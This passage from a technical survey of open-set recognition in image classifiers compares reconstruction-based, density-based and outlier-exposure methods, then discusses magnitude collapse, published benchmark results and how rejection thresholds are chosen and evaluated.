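The code is too short to store any image exactly, so the autoencoder has to rely on regularities in its training images. An image from an unknown class may lack these regularities, and the autoencoder may then reconstruct it inaccurately. If so, a system can reject images with a high reconstruction error $R(x)$.

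Suppose an image has two pixels and the code is a single number. In every training image the two pixels are equally bright, so the autoencoder can store their average and assign it to both. It rebuilds (0.9, 0.9) exactly but turns (0.9, 0.1) into (0.5, 0.5), a total error of 0.8. Now suppose one known class has brightness below 0.2 and the other has brightness above 0.8. The grey image (0.5, 0.5) belongs to neither, yet the autoencoder rebuilds it perfectly, because storing the average works for any image with equally bright pixels. In *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue more generally that a single autoencoder for all known classes learns a continuous surface, which can run through the gaps between them.

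### Codes as extra features

*Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) presents CROSR, which trains one network to classify and reconstruct images. Small side branches compress the activations at several depths into codes, typically of 32 numbers each, and a decoder rebuilds the image from these codes. The codes should preserve details that the logits lose. After training, CROSR joins the codes to the logits, measures the distance from the combined vector to each class mean, and fits Weibull curves to the distances, as OpenMax does. It bases rejection on these distances rather than on reconstruction error.

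Yoshihashi and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 and used cropped ImageNet pictures as unknown images. The next table gives the F-measure, averaged over the ten known classes and "unknown". DenseNet is the stronger of the two networks.

| Training and score | Plain network | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only, OpenMax | 0.660 | 0.696 |
| Classification and reconstruction, OpenMax | 0.655 | 0.729 |
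| Classification and reconstruction, CROSR | 0.721 | 0.733 |

They conclude that adding the reconstruction loss alone doesn't help on natural images. That holds for the plain network, but with DenseNet the loss produced nearly all of the gain, and the codes added at most 0.004 on any of the four sets of unknown images.

CROSR also had trouble with an apparently easy case, in which the known classes were handwritten digits and the unknown images were random noise. Its F-measure was 0.826, compared with 0.890 for OpenMax on an ordinary network. Replacing the distance from the class mean with a one-class SVM raised CROSR's F-measure to 0.979, so the codes contained the necessary information. But the same change lowered its F-measure from 0.793 to 0.702 when the unknown images were characters from other alphabets.

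### Rebuilding the image under each label

Oza and Patel (2019), in *C2AE*, train an encoder and classifier in the ordinary way, freeze them, and then train a decoder that receives a label along with the code. For label $k$, two small networks produce a list of multipliers $\gamma_k$ and a list of shifts $\beta_k$, which change the code $z$ to

$$z_k = \gamma_k \odot z + \beta_k$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists number by number. When the label is right, the decoder learns to rebuild the image. When it is wrong, the decoder's target is a training image from another class, so the result should look little like the original. A raccoon has no right label, so all its reconstructions should be poor.

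At test time, the system tries every label and compares the lowest error with a threshold. If the error is low enough, it accepts the image, but it takes the label from the classifier. Here are some made-up errors, with a threshold of 0.15:

| Image | Error as "cat" | Error as "dog" | Error as "horse" | Classifier's label | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.33 | cat | unknown |
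| Typical cat | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 | cat | cat |
| Unusual dog | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.36 | cat | cat |

The raccoon's lowest error is 0.22, so the system rejects it even though the classifier labels it "cat". The dog passes because its error as "dog" is low, but the classifier then labels it "cat". *Deep Learning Based Open Set Acoustic Scene Classification* (2020), which adapts C2AE to recordings of places such as offices and metro stations, points out this weakness and instead checks the error for the predicted class. That error would be 0.29 for the dog, so the system would reject it. This avoids a wrong label but still fails to identify a known class. Choosing the label with the lowest error would have given "dog".

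To set the threshold, Oza and Patel use the errors of known images under wrong labels as a substitute for the errors of unknown images. They choose the $\tau$ that minimises

$$(1-p_u)\,P(R_{\text{right}} > \tau) + p_u\,P(R_{\text{wrong}} < \tau)$$

where $p_u$ is the assumed share of unknown inputs. In a test on faces they set $p_u$ to half the openness, which a developer wouldn't know, although a fixed value of 0.5 did only slightly worse. The substitution is a bigger assumption. The two sets of errors had similar distributions on photographed house numbers, but a raccoon isn't simply a cat with the wrong label. The method also has to run the decoder once per known class, or 1,000 times per image for the standard ImageNet classes.

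### A separate distribution of codes for each class

A variational autoencoder turns each image into a normal distribution over codes, with a mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each number in the code. Training pulls all these distributions towards a single one centred at zero, which makes the codes a poor basis for telling classes apart. CGDL, which Sun, Yang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition*, gives each class $k$ its own learned centre $\mu^{(k)}$. For an image of that class, the penalty is

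$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left[(\mu_j - \mu_j^{(k)})^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right]$$

This is zero when the image's distribution is centred on $\mu^{(k)}$ with a variance of 1. The full loss also includes reconstruction and classification error.

After training, Sun and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the codes of each class's correctly classified training images. For an image with code $z$, they compute $P_k(z)$, which is 1 minus the probability that a random code from class $k$ is closer to the class mean than $z$ in every dimension. In *Open Set Recognition with Conditional Probabilistic Generative Models* (2020), a follow-up to CGDL, the system rejects an image if $P_k(z)$ is too low for every class or if the reconstruction error is above a threshold that accepts 95% of the training images.

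The formula for $P_k$ is flawed because it can give the highest possible value, 1, to a code far from the class mean. For example, if a code has two numbers, each measured in standard deviations from that mean, a code at (3, 3) gets a $P_k$ of 0.005. A code at (0, 100) gets 1 because no code's first number can be closer to the mean. The system therefore depends on the reconstruction error to reject such an image.

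### Why pixels can mislead

Reconstruction error gives every pixel the same weight, and Sun and Dong object that many pixels have nothing to do with the class. Suppose an animal covers 10 of an image's 100 pixels. A horse in front of a detailed hedge might have an error of 0.02 on each animal pixel and 0.05 on each background pixel, for a total of 4.7. A raccoon against a clear sky might have errors of 0.2 and 0.01, for a total of 2.9. The raccoon image has the lower total error, even though the decoder's error on the animal itself is ten times higher.

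More powerful generative models can also supply the reconstruction. A system can add noise to a photograph, remove the noise with a diffusion model, and compare the result with the original. It can also hide some patches and use a masked model to fill them in. In both cases, a developer has to choose how much of the image to destroy. If enough of the raccoon remains visible, the model may restore it accurately. If too little remains, the model may produce a cat instead, but it may also change the pose and background of real cats, which raises their reconstruction errors too.

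### Rebuilding features instead

Huang and colleagues rebuild the classifier's features, which should contain less irrelevant background. Their method, class-specific semantic reconstruction (CSSR), gives each known class a small autoencoder $A_k$ on top of the network. The error of each autoencoder takes the place of a logit:

$$d_k(z) = \lVert z - A_k(z) \rVert_1, \qquad p_k(z) = \frac{e^{-\gamma d_k(z)}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma d_j(z)}}$$

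The subscript 1 means the error is the sum of absolute differences. The network picks the class whose autoencoder reconstructs the features $z$ best, and cross-entropy trains the network and autoencoders together. A prototype is the special case of an autoencoder that returns the same point for every input. CSSR allows each class a surface of points, so cats can differ from one another. Separate surfaces can also leave the gaps between classes empty.

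Huang and colleagues prove that with absolute distance, an image's probability of belonging to its class is highest at the class's prototype, whereas with squared distance it can be higher beyond the prototype. But even with absolute distance, other points can have the same highest probability. With one feature and prototypes at −3 and 3, an image at 3 has distances of 6 and 0, while one at 100 has distances of 103 and 97. The difference is 6 in both cases, so the loss is the same and doesn't move the distant image closer to its prototype.

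Moving to features also creates a new problem. Unknown images tend to activate features weakly, and weak features are easy to rebuild. The autoencoders have no added constants, so they return a feature vector of zeros unchanged, with an error of exactly 0. This reverses the original premise, since the least familiar images can have the lowest errors. Huang and colleagues correct for it with the score

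$$s(z) = -\frac{d_k(z)}{\lVert z \rVert_1^2}$$

where $k$ is the predicted class. A cat with an error of 2 and a magnitude of 20 scores −0.005. A raccoon with an error of 1 and a magnitude of 5 scores −0.04, so it now ranks below the cat.

They compared scores on a 30-class subset of ImageNet, with ten known classes. Error divided by magnitude had an AUROC of 91.3%, and magnitude alone had 91.5%. Combining them as above gave 94.8%, compared with 93.5% for MSP on an ordinary network. The best single score on the same CSSR network, at 95.5%, measured how strongly an image activated the features typical of its predicted class, without using reconstruction error. In this test, CSSR's training therefore seems to have helped more through the features it produced than through the errors.

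The background still had some influence on CSSR. Among the unknown images that it most confidently classified as aircraft, sailboats caused the most confusion. Huang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the two have similar backgrounds and textures.

### Rejecting improbable features

A density model estimates how probable an input is under the distribution of the training data, so a system can reject inputs with low probability. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, use a flow model, an invertible network $D$ that transforms the features $F(x)$ of known images until they follow a standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}$. The log-likelihood of the features is then

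$$\log p(F(x)) = \log \mathcal{N}\big(D(F(x))\big) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial D}{\partial F}\right|$$

The last term accounts for how much $D$ stretches the space. If a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, $D$ only needs to double it. The feature's density is then 0.80 at 0 and 0.009 at 1.5.

OpenHybrid sends an encoder's features to both a classifier and a flow model, and trains all three together. On CIFAR10, this gave an F-measure of 0.865, compared with 0.791 when the encoder and classifier were trained first and frozen. However, joint training can raise the log-likelihood of every image without separating known from unknown any better. If the encoder halves all 512 features and the flow model adjusts, each log-likelihood rises by 512 × log 2, or about 355. The classifier can compensate with larger weights, so the classification loss doesn't necessarily prevent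 this.

Zhang and colleagues chose features over pixels because Nalisnick and colleagues had found that a flow model trained on CIFAR10's images of animals and vehicles gave photos of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR10 images. Zhang and colleagues saw the same reversal with an earlier flow-based method, but their own model, OpenHybrid, separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 99.8%.

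They admit that they can't explain the improvement theoretically. High likelihood can be misleading in feature space too. Suppose $D$ turns known images into 512 independent standard normal numbers. The squares of those numbers add up to about 512 for a typical image, so an input that $D$ maps to all zeros has a log-density about 256 higher. A likelihood threshold would accept this input, even though almost no known image lies near that point. Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed testing whether the likelihood is typical of the training data, instead of just high, but their test uses batches of inputs.

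Features can also lose the evidence that would reveal an unknown class. If the encoder gives the raccoon a cat's features, CSSR reconstructs them well and OpenHybrid assigns them a high probability. Yoshihashi and colleagues added codes to CROSR to preserve such details, whereas Huang and colleagues work with features partly to discard details. A ringed tail and a patch of sky may both be irrelevant to separating cats from dogs, so training for classification does little to make the network keep the tail and discard the sky.

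### The published results

The next table gives published AUROC figures in per cent. The last row is the retrained ordinary network of Vaze and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with MSP, older result | 67.7 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| CROSR | 88.3 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
| C2AE | 89.5 | 93.7 | 74.8 |
| CGDL | 90.3 | 95.0 | 76.2 |
| OpenHybrid | 95.0 | 95.5 | 79.3 |
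| CSSR | 91.3 | 96.2 | 82.3 |
| Ordinary network with MLS, retrained | 93.6 | 96.5 | 83.0 |

These figures are mainly of historical interest because the methods used different networks and amounts of training. Only OpenHybrid's CIFAR10 result is higher than the one in the last row, although the results looked like large advances over the first row.

Vaze and colleagues failed to match OpenHybrid's published results, but they trained it for only 600 passes through the data with 128 images per batch, compared with the original's 10,000 passes and batches of 1,024. The original network was trained on each image about 17 times as often, but its weights were updated only about twice as many times because the batches were larger, so shorter training may not fully explain the gap in results.

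Results on the resized LSUN scenes that CROSR and CSSR used as unknown images also call for caution. One variant of CSSR, which averaged the features across the image before classifying it, beat an ordinary network by 3.2 points of AUROC on these images but trailed it by 2.6 points on a harder version of the same dataset. The full CSSR method beat the ordinary network on both.

Huang and colleagues also tested CSSR with 100 ImageNet classes as known and the other 900 as unknown. AUROC was 93.7%, compared with 91.0% for an ordinary network of the same size. At a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, CSSR rejected 62.4% of unknown ones and the ordinary network rejected 51.8%. AUOSCR rose less, from 77.4% to 78.1%. An earlier paper had reported an AUROC of 79.7% for a larger ordinary network in the same set-up. Compared with that weaker baseline, CSSR's gain would have looked about five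 times as large. Training CSSR from scratch on all 1,000 classes took 225 hours, compared with 140 for an ordinary network, but adding its autoencoders to an already trained network took only eight.

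## Training on stand-ins for unknown classes

Autoencoders and density models learn only from the known classes. Developers can also train a network to reject stand-ins for unknown classes, in the hope that it will then reject other unfamiliar inputs. Some methods generate the stand-ins from known images, while others use real images of other classes, called known unknowns.

### Generated stand-ins

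Most of the generators come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In 2017, Ge, Demyanov and Garnavi proposed Generative OpenMax, whose generator also takes a class label. A mixed label, such as half cat and half dog, produces images that belong to neither class. The classifier learns to assign these images to an extra output, and OpenMax then adjusts the classifier's logits.

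Neal, Olson and colleagues, in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, start from a training image and look for a similar one that belongs to no known class. An encoder $E$ turns the image $x$ into a code, and a generator $G$ turns codes into images. If $C_k$ is the classifier's logit for class $k$, the method searches for the code

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \lVert z - E(x) \rVert^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{C_k(G(z))}\Big)$$

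The first term keeps the new code close to the original, and the second is low only if every known-class logit is low. Suppose a cat has logits of 5 for cat, 0 for dog and −1 for horse, so the total is 5.02. Moving the code by a distance of 1 adds 1 to the first term. If the move changes the logits to −1, −2 and −2, the total falls to 1.49. If it instead turns the cat into a dog, with logits of −1, 4 and −2, the total is 5.03, which is no improvement.

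The resulting images train an extra "unknown" output. Because they lie just outside the known classes, they should help determine the boundary, as support vectors do for an SVM. However, low logits don't guarantee that the object has changed. If the generated image still shows a cat, training on it teaches the network to reject some cats.

The confusing samples in ARPL+CS also come from a GAN. Its generator is trained to make images that the discriminator classifies as real but whose features are at similar distances from all the reciprocal points. The classifier then learns to give these images equal class probabilities.

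OpenGAN, which Kong and Ramanan introduced in 2021, can generate feature vectors instead of pixels, an easier task than generating whole photographs. It uses the discriminator itself as the rejection score. This creates a problem, because the best possible discriminator computes

$$D(F) = \frac{p(F)}{p(F) + q(F)}$$

where $p$ is the density of real known features and $q$ the density of generated ones. A perfect generator would make the two equal. $D$ would then be 0.5 wherever known features occur, and training would no longer determine its value anywhere else. Kong and Ramanan therefore save the discriminator at many stages of training and pick the one that best separates known examples from real unknown ones. Wang and colleagues also mention this use of real examples for model selection.

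### What a generator can't supply

If no known class has a ringed tail, a generator trained on those classes is unlikely to produce one. Its images can still teach the network to accept a smaller region around each known class, and a raccoon may then fall outside it. Which raccoons benefit depends on the method:

- Generative OpenMax provides examples between known classes, so it gives little help with a raccoon on the far side of the cats.
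- Counterfactual images can lie on any side of the cats, but only where the generator can produce an image.
- Confusing samples cover the area around the reciprocal points. A raccoon with a long feature vector, far from that area, can still pass as a cat.
- OpenGAN covers whatever its generator produced before the chosen stage. The real examples used for the choice also favour a discriminator that rejects things like them.

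The results for generated stand-ins are mixed. The counterfactual method, OSRCI, performed far worse than an ordinary network on TinyImageNet even after Vaze and colleagues retrained it. Bisgin and colleagues tested PROSER, which blends the hidden activations of two images from known classes, in their own implementation. The original code didn't check that the two images came from different classes. On P2, PROSER had a higher AUROC than MSP on an ordinary network (79.8% vs. 77.3%), but on the harder P3 its AUROC was slightly lower (79.5% vs. 80.1%).

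### Flat outputs and short feature vectors

Real known unknowns avoid the need for a generator. Dhamija and colleagues train on them without an extra output, using the entropic open-set loss:

$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } y \\ -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a known unknown} \end{cases}$$

The second line is lowest when all the class probabilities are equal. If a teapot has logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.5 for cat, dog and horse, its loss is 1.60. Equal logits would reduce it to 1.10, the minimum for three classes.

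If the last layer has no constants $b_k$, a feature vector of zeros makes all the logits equal. But other vectors do so too. With three classes and 512 features, there is normally a 510-dimensional space of them, so a teapot could still have a long feature vector. The Objectosphere loss removes these alternatives by adding a penalty on magnitude:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert F(x) \rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to a known class} \\ \lVert F(x) \rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a known unknown} \end{cases}$$

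With $\xi = 10$, a cat image whose feature vector has magnitude 6 gets a penalty of $16\lambda$, and one with magnitude 12 gets none. A teapot image with magnitude 6 gets a penalty of $36\lambda$, which reaches zero only if the feature vector is all zeros.

Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with letters as known unknowns, and tested it on Devanagari characters. Ordinary training gave the digits an average magnitude of 95 and the Devanagari characters 32. The averages were 50 and 1.5 with the entropic loss, and 77 and 2.2 with Objectosphere. Ordinary training had no usable threshold at a false positive rate of 0.001. At that rate, the CCR was 0.44 for a K+1 classifier (an ordinary network with an extra "other" output), 0.87 for the entropic loss and 0.91 for Objectosphere.

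The advantage was smaller on photographs. The networks were trained with CIFAR10 as the known classes and half of the broad categories of CIFAR100 as known unknowns, then tested on the other half. At a false positive rate of 0.01, the CCR was 0.23 for ordinary training, 0.34 for K+1, 0.35 for the entropic loss and 0.36 for Objectosphere. Multiplying the softmax probability by the feature magnitude raised the Objectosphere result to 0.43. When the unknown images were house numbers, the entropic loss scored 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.46 for ordinary training.

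*Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) compares the Objectosphere and entropic losses on light spectra from 20 amino acids. It reports that Objectosphere left 0.26% of results on the known substances inconclusive, 89% fewer than the entropic loss.

The choice of known unknowns affects which other classes a network learns to reject. Dhamija and colleagues found that training a digit classifier to reject letters also helped it reject CIFAR photographs, but training it to reject photographs didn't help it reject letters. A network can reject a photograph by its colours and textures without learning the shapes of digits.

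Bisgin and colleagues measured how far the benefit extends to new classes. The next table gives the AUROC of MSP, in per cent, with ordinary training and with the entropic loss.

| Protocol | New images of the known unknowns | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 78.1 → 99.3 | 88.1 → 96.6 |
| P2 | 70.2 → 91.8 | 77.3 → 81.8 |
| P3 | 73.6 → 91.2 | 80.1 → 83.4 |

On P3, the gain was 17.6 points for classes that the network had learned to reject but only 3.3 for the rest. The 3.3-point gain disappeared when MLS was used as the score. Known unknowns are therefore most useful when a developer can predict what the system will need to reject.

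### The extra output

Van den Bergh and colleagues compute the rejection score of a K+1 classifier from the highest probability or logit among the K known classes, ignoring the extra output. They argue that the extra probability adds no information because, when it is high, the known-class probabilities must be low.

When MSP and MLS are computed over only the known classes, they can lose information from a K+1 network's "other" output. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.4 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.2 for "other", while a second has 0.4 for cat and 0.6 for "other". MSP gives both images 0.4, even though the first probably shows a known animal and the second probably doesn't. MLS can lose more information because the extra logit has no effect on it, so a K+1 network with MLS benefits from the known unknowns only through their effect on its features and weights.

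### Five training methods and five scores

Van den Bergh and colleagues combined five training methods with five postprocessors. Cross-entropy and ARPL used only known classes, while K+1, Objectosphere and outlier exposure also used known unknowns. Outlier exposure is essentially the entropic loss with half the weight on the known unknowns. The postprocessors were MSP, OpenMax, MLS, PostMax and GHOST. The last three are magnitude-aware, meaning their scores depend on the length of the feature vector.

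For CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, another 10 or 50 classes from CIFAR100 served as known unknowns, separate from the unknown classes in the test. With MSP, known unknowns raised AUOSCR most on CIFAR+50, by 5.9 points, from 90.4% with cross-entropy to 96.3% with K+1. The other two methods each scored 96.2%. Switching the cross-entropy network from MSP to MLS would have gained 2.1 of those points with no extra data.

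The ImageNet protocols gave a different picture. The next table shows AUOSCR in per cent, with MSP first and PostMax second.

| Training | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.6 / 76.7 | 64.9 / 68.8 | 78.1 / 78.9 |
| ARPL | 76.4 / 77.5 | 66.1 / 69.8 | 78.4 / 79.3 |
| K+1 | 77.5 / 77.7 | 68.5 / 71.8 | 77.8 / 79.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 77.4 / 77.4 | 66.9 / 67.9 | 77.7 / 77.0 |
| Objectosphere | 77.7 / 77.9 | 67.8 / 68.4 | 78.1 / 76.9 |

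When training included known unknowns, the effect of changing the score depended strongly on the loss, whereas the two choices were nearly independent for cross-entropy and ARPL. On P3, replacing MSP with PostMax improved K+1 by 1.9 points but worsened outlier exposure by 0.7 and Objectosphere by 1.2.

Van den Bergh and colleagues also report a gain of 8.3 points on P3 for K+1 with PostMax. This seems to be a gain in operational open-set accuracy, not AUOSCR, over K+1 with MSP, though their results table gives 70.7% for MSP and 79.4% for PostMax, a difference of 8.7 points. But that baseline was unusually poor. A cross-entropy network scored 78.2% with MSP and 79.1% with PostMax, so the best K+1 system was only 0.3 points ahead of the best ordinary one on this measure.

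K+1 with MSP probably did poorly because of its threshold. On P2, it had a higher AUROC than cross-entropy with MSP (84.5% against 80.1%), but its operational accuracy was 11 points lower. The researchers chose each threshold on validation data, where the examples to reject came from the known unknowns. A K+1 network has learned to reject those classes, so a threshold that works for them can be too lenient for new ones.

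### Magnitude collapse

Van den Bergh and colleagues attribute the weak results of outlier exposure and Objectosphere to *magnitude collapse*. These losses shorten the feature vectors of known unknowns. If a known class closely resembles the known unknowns, the network can't easily shorten their vectors without shortening that class's vectors too, so the class also moves towards the origin. There it overlaps with unknown images and with other known classes that have moved the same way, and no postprocessor can separate images that have the same features.

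In a network whose known classes are the ten digits, a vertical stroke might be equally likely to be the digit 1 or the letter l. Under the entropic loss, the stroke's average target is 0.55 for "1" and 0.05 for each other digit. The best logit for "1" is only 2.4 above the rest, which a short feature vector can produce. The Objectosphere penalty acts directly on the vector's magnitude and, on its own, is minimized at $\xi/2$.

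When a K+1 classifier has targets of 0.5 for "1", 0.5 for "other" and 0 for the remaining nine digits, its loss keeps falling as the first two logits rise above the other nine, which favours a long feature vector. More generally, the network has to give the correct output a high probability for known unknowns as well as known classes, which requires a large gap between logits. With 30 known classes and one extra output, a gap of 8.0 between the two highest logits guarantees a probability of at least 99% for the top output. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so much of that gap has to come from the features.

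In this example, MSP would be about 0.5 under either loss. The losses differ in the feature magnitudes they produce, which may be why K+1 had no advantage on P3 until the researchers used a score that takes magnitude into account. Small magnitudes are a particular problem for PostMax because it divides the logit by the magnitude. A known image with a logit of 8 and a magnitude of 20 scores 0.4, but an unknown one with a logit of 0.5 and a magnitude of 0.5 scores 1. Collapsed features often had magnitudes below 1, so van den Bergh and colleagues added 1 to the divisor, which changes these scores to 0.38 and 0.33. PostMax still did badly on P3 with both of the losses that shrink feature magnitudes.

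To test the mechanism directly, they trained on digits, used the letters a to m as known unknowns, and held out n to z as unknowns. Some handwritten i's and l's look like a 1, and some g's look like a 9. The table gives the lowest and highest CCR across the five postprocessors, in per cent.

| Digit | Cross-entropy | ARPL | K+1 | Outlier exposure | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1–97.6 | 86.7–96.9 | 67.0–94.8 | 65.7–86.6 | 58.1–88.7 |
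| 9 | 89.5–91.9 | 89.5–92.2 | 92.4–95.6 | 94.2–97.2 | 93.6–95.3 |
| Others | 86.7–97.9 | 83.8–98.0 | 95.2–99.5 | 96.7–99.8 | 97.7–99.6 |

Both shrinking losses pulled the features of 1 and 9 towards the origin. Recognition of the 1 got worse, but the 9 was recognized better than under cross-entropy, so shorter features don't always mean worse recognition. The CCR for the 1 also fell under K+1, to 67.0% with one of the scores. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because no system can accept every 1 and reject every l that looks identical to it.

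For the shrinking losses, the average magnitude of a known class accounted for up to 38% of the variation in CCR between classes on P3, but usually less than 10% on the easier P1. Average closed-set accuracy on P3 was only modestly lower, at 84.6% for outlier exposure and 84.9% for Objectosphere, compared with 85.7% for cross-entropy, though these results have no error bars. The pattern recurred on P2 with Swin-B, where K+1 with a magnitude-aware score again did best.

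### The data or the loss

Wang and colleagues had already found that outlier exposure did well on small tests and badly on larger ones, but they blamed the choice of known unknowns. On the small open-set tests, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC with MLS from 90.3% to 93.6%, although AUROC fell by a point on TinyImageNet. For the larger tests, they used either Places or YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs, as known unknowns. AUROC with MLS is given in per cent for the Easy and Hard unknown classes.

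| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80.3 / 75.1 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 90.7 / 82.6 |
| Outlier exposure, Places | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 88.4 / 79.2 |
| Outlier exposure, YFCC15M | 79.4 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 70.3 | 74.2 / 66.6 |

They then measured how close the known unknowns were to the test images in feature space, and found that detection improved as the two came closer. On the small tests, outlier exposure did worse when they replaced the original 300,000 random images with YFCC15M. Only the images changed in that comparison, so the choice of images matters.

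The failure also depends on how the loss treats images that resemble known classes. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained K+1 and outlier exposure on identical known unknowns. If the images alone were responsible, both methods should have suffered. On P3 with PostMax, outlier exposure scored 1.9 points of AUOSCR below cross-entropy, while K+1 scored 0.8 points above it.

Magnitude collapse may not explain the much larger losses on birds and aircraft, though. Web photographs probably include many of both, which would fit the explanation, but scenes from Places look much less like a bird than one hunting dog looks like another. Training a K+1 classifier on the same Places and YFCC15M images would test the explanation, but neither group did this.

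The advantage of K+1 also depends on how much weight the known unknowns get. Bisgin and colleagues had earlier found the opposite ranking on the same protocols, with the entropic loss ahead of K+1 in nearly every comparison. But they weighted the classes in K+1 equally, so on P3 all 97 classes of known unknowns together got 1/152 of the weight in the loss. Under the entropic loss, every image had the same weight, and the known unknowns got about 39% of the total. Van den Bergh and colleagues trained K+1 with standard cross-entropy, without class weights. They also changed the optimiser, so the weighting may not explain the whole reversal.

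## Setting the threshold and knowing what it guarantees

Known unknowns can improve a network's scores, but someone still has to choose the threshold $\tau$. The usual method is to score held-out known inputs and pick the $\tau$ that accepts 95% of them. This works with any rejection score and needs no examples of unknown classes, so it doesn't control how many unknown inputs are accepted.

A threshold that accepts 95% of known images can accept very different shares of unknown ones. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested PostMax on the Hiera-H transformer in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (2024). At that threshold, PostMax accepted 21% of the species photographs in iNaturalist and 58% of the images in NINCO. With MSP, the figures were 37% and 62%.

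The 95% acceptance rate is an estimate. With 200 held-out images, its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 93% or 97%.

### How common the unknown inputs are

Suppose a system accepts 95% of known inputs and 20% of unknown ones, and receives 10,000 inputs.

| | 1% are unknown | 50% are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Known inputs rejected | 495 | 250 |
| Unknown inputs rejected | 80 | 4,000 |
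| Share of rejections that are right | 14% | 94% |
| Known inputs accepted | 9,405 | 4,750 |
| Unknown inputs accepted | 20 | 1,000 |
| Share of accepted inputs that are unknown | 0.2% | 17% |

When unknown inputs are rare, 495 of the 575 rejected inputs belong to known classes. When half the inputs are unknown, nearly all rejections are correct, but about one in six accepted inputs belongs to an unknown class and so gets a wrong label. AUROC and AUOSCR would be the same in both cases. With these two rates, most rejections are correct only if unknown inputs make up more than about 6% of the total.

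### One threshold or one per class

With a single threshold, an overall acceptance rate of 95% can hide poor results for one class, just as an average CCR can. If the held-out set has 900 cats and 100 dogs, a threshold that rejects 9 cats and 41 dogs meets the 95% target but accepts only 59% of the dogs. In the GHOST paper, Rabinowitz and colleagues warned that such differences between classes could be unfair to those that do worst.

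The developer could instead set a threshold for each predicted class, so that the system accepts 95% of the cats and 95% of the dogs. The lower threshold for dogs accepts more unknown animals that the network labels "dog". Each threshold also depends on less data. With 20 held-out dogs, 5% is one dog, so the lowest-scoring dog alone determines the threshold.

Cruz and colleagues object that averaging the F-measure over classes amounts to using a different threshold for each class, so an input can count as several known classes and as unknown at the same time. This happens if the system tests every class separately, but not if it first picks a class and then applies only that class's threshold.

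### Operational open-set accuracy

Cruz and colleagues choose the threshold with examples of both kinds. They define open-set accuracy as

$$\text{OSA}(\tau) = w\,\text{CCR}(\tau) + (1-w)\,\big(1-\text{FPR}(\tau)\big)$$

where $w$ is the weight on known inputs, usually their share of the data. The developer finds the $\tau$ with the highest value on validation data, which consist of known images and a surrogate set of other classes that stand in for the unknown ones. Operational open-set accuracy (OOSA) is the accuracy on the test data at that same $\tau$.

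The weight $w$ can change which threshold is best. In the earlier test with ten inputs, the best threshold is 0.35 if $w$ is 0.9, which gives an accuracy of 0.78. If $w$ is 0.1, the best threshold is 0.78, which gives an accuracy of 0.92.

In their main experiment, the validation data were 10,000 known images and 9,800 unknown images from the Hard ImageNet classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. PostMax had the highest OOSA on all seven sets of unknown test images. On the Easy classes with Hiera-H, it scored 0.818 and MSP scored 0.740. But that test had 50,000 unknown images and 10,000 known ones. If $w$ was the share of known images, as in most of their experiments, a system that rejected everything would have scored 0.83. The validation data had almost equal numbers of known and unknown images, which tended to give a threshold that was too lenient for this test.

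Cruz and colleagues also reversed the roles, choosing the threshold with Easy classes and testing on Hard ones. PostMax fell to 0.634, below MSP's 0.673, even though its AUROC on the same images was higher (77% against 73%). Using Easy classes probably set the threshold too low for PostMax. The share of unknown images also rose from half in validation to about five sixths in the test, so the two effects are hard to separate. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the Hard classes are closer to fine-grained categorisation than to a typical open-set problem, but a badly chosen threshold does the most damage when unknowns are this similar to the known classes.

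### Which decisions to send to a person

Even a well-chosen threshold leaves some wrong decisions among both the accepted and the rejected inputs. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) keep the threshold fixed and rank the decisions by how likely they are to be wrong, so that a person can check the riskiest first (*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*).

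Their method, MPRisk, estimates a probability $P_k$ for each known class and $P_0$ for "unknown", assuming beforehand that half of all inputs are unknown. The risk depends on what the system decided:

- If it accepted the input as class $c$, the input may be unknown, with probability $P_0$, or belong to another known class, with probability $\sum_{j \neq c} P_j$.
- If it rejected the input, the risk is $1 - P_0$, the probability that the input belongs to a known class.

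An image accepted as a cat, with probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for unknown ($P_0$), has a total risk of 0.4. A rejected image with a $P_0$ of 0.8 has a risk of 0.2.

A badly blurred cat can land so far from every known class that $P_0$ is almost 1, so its rejection looks safe. MPRisk therefore adds a penalty for rejected inputs whose features are too vague to point to any particular unknown class. It takes a weighted sum of the four terms, with weights tuned on validation data that include labelled errors.

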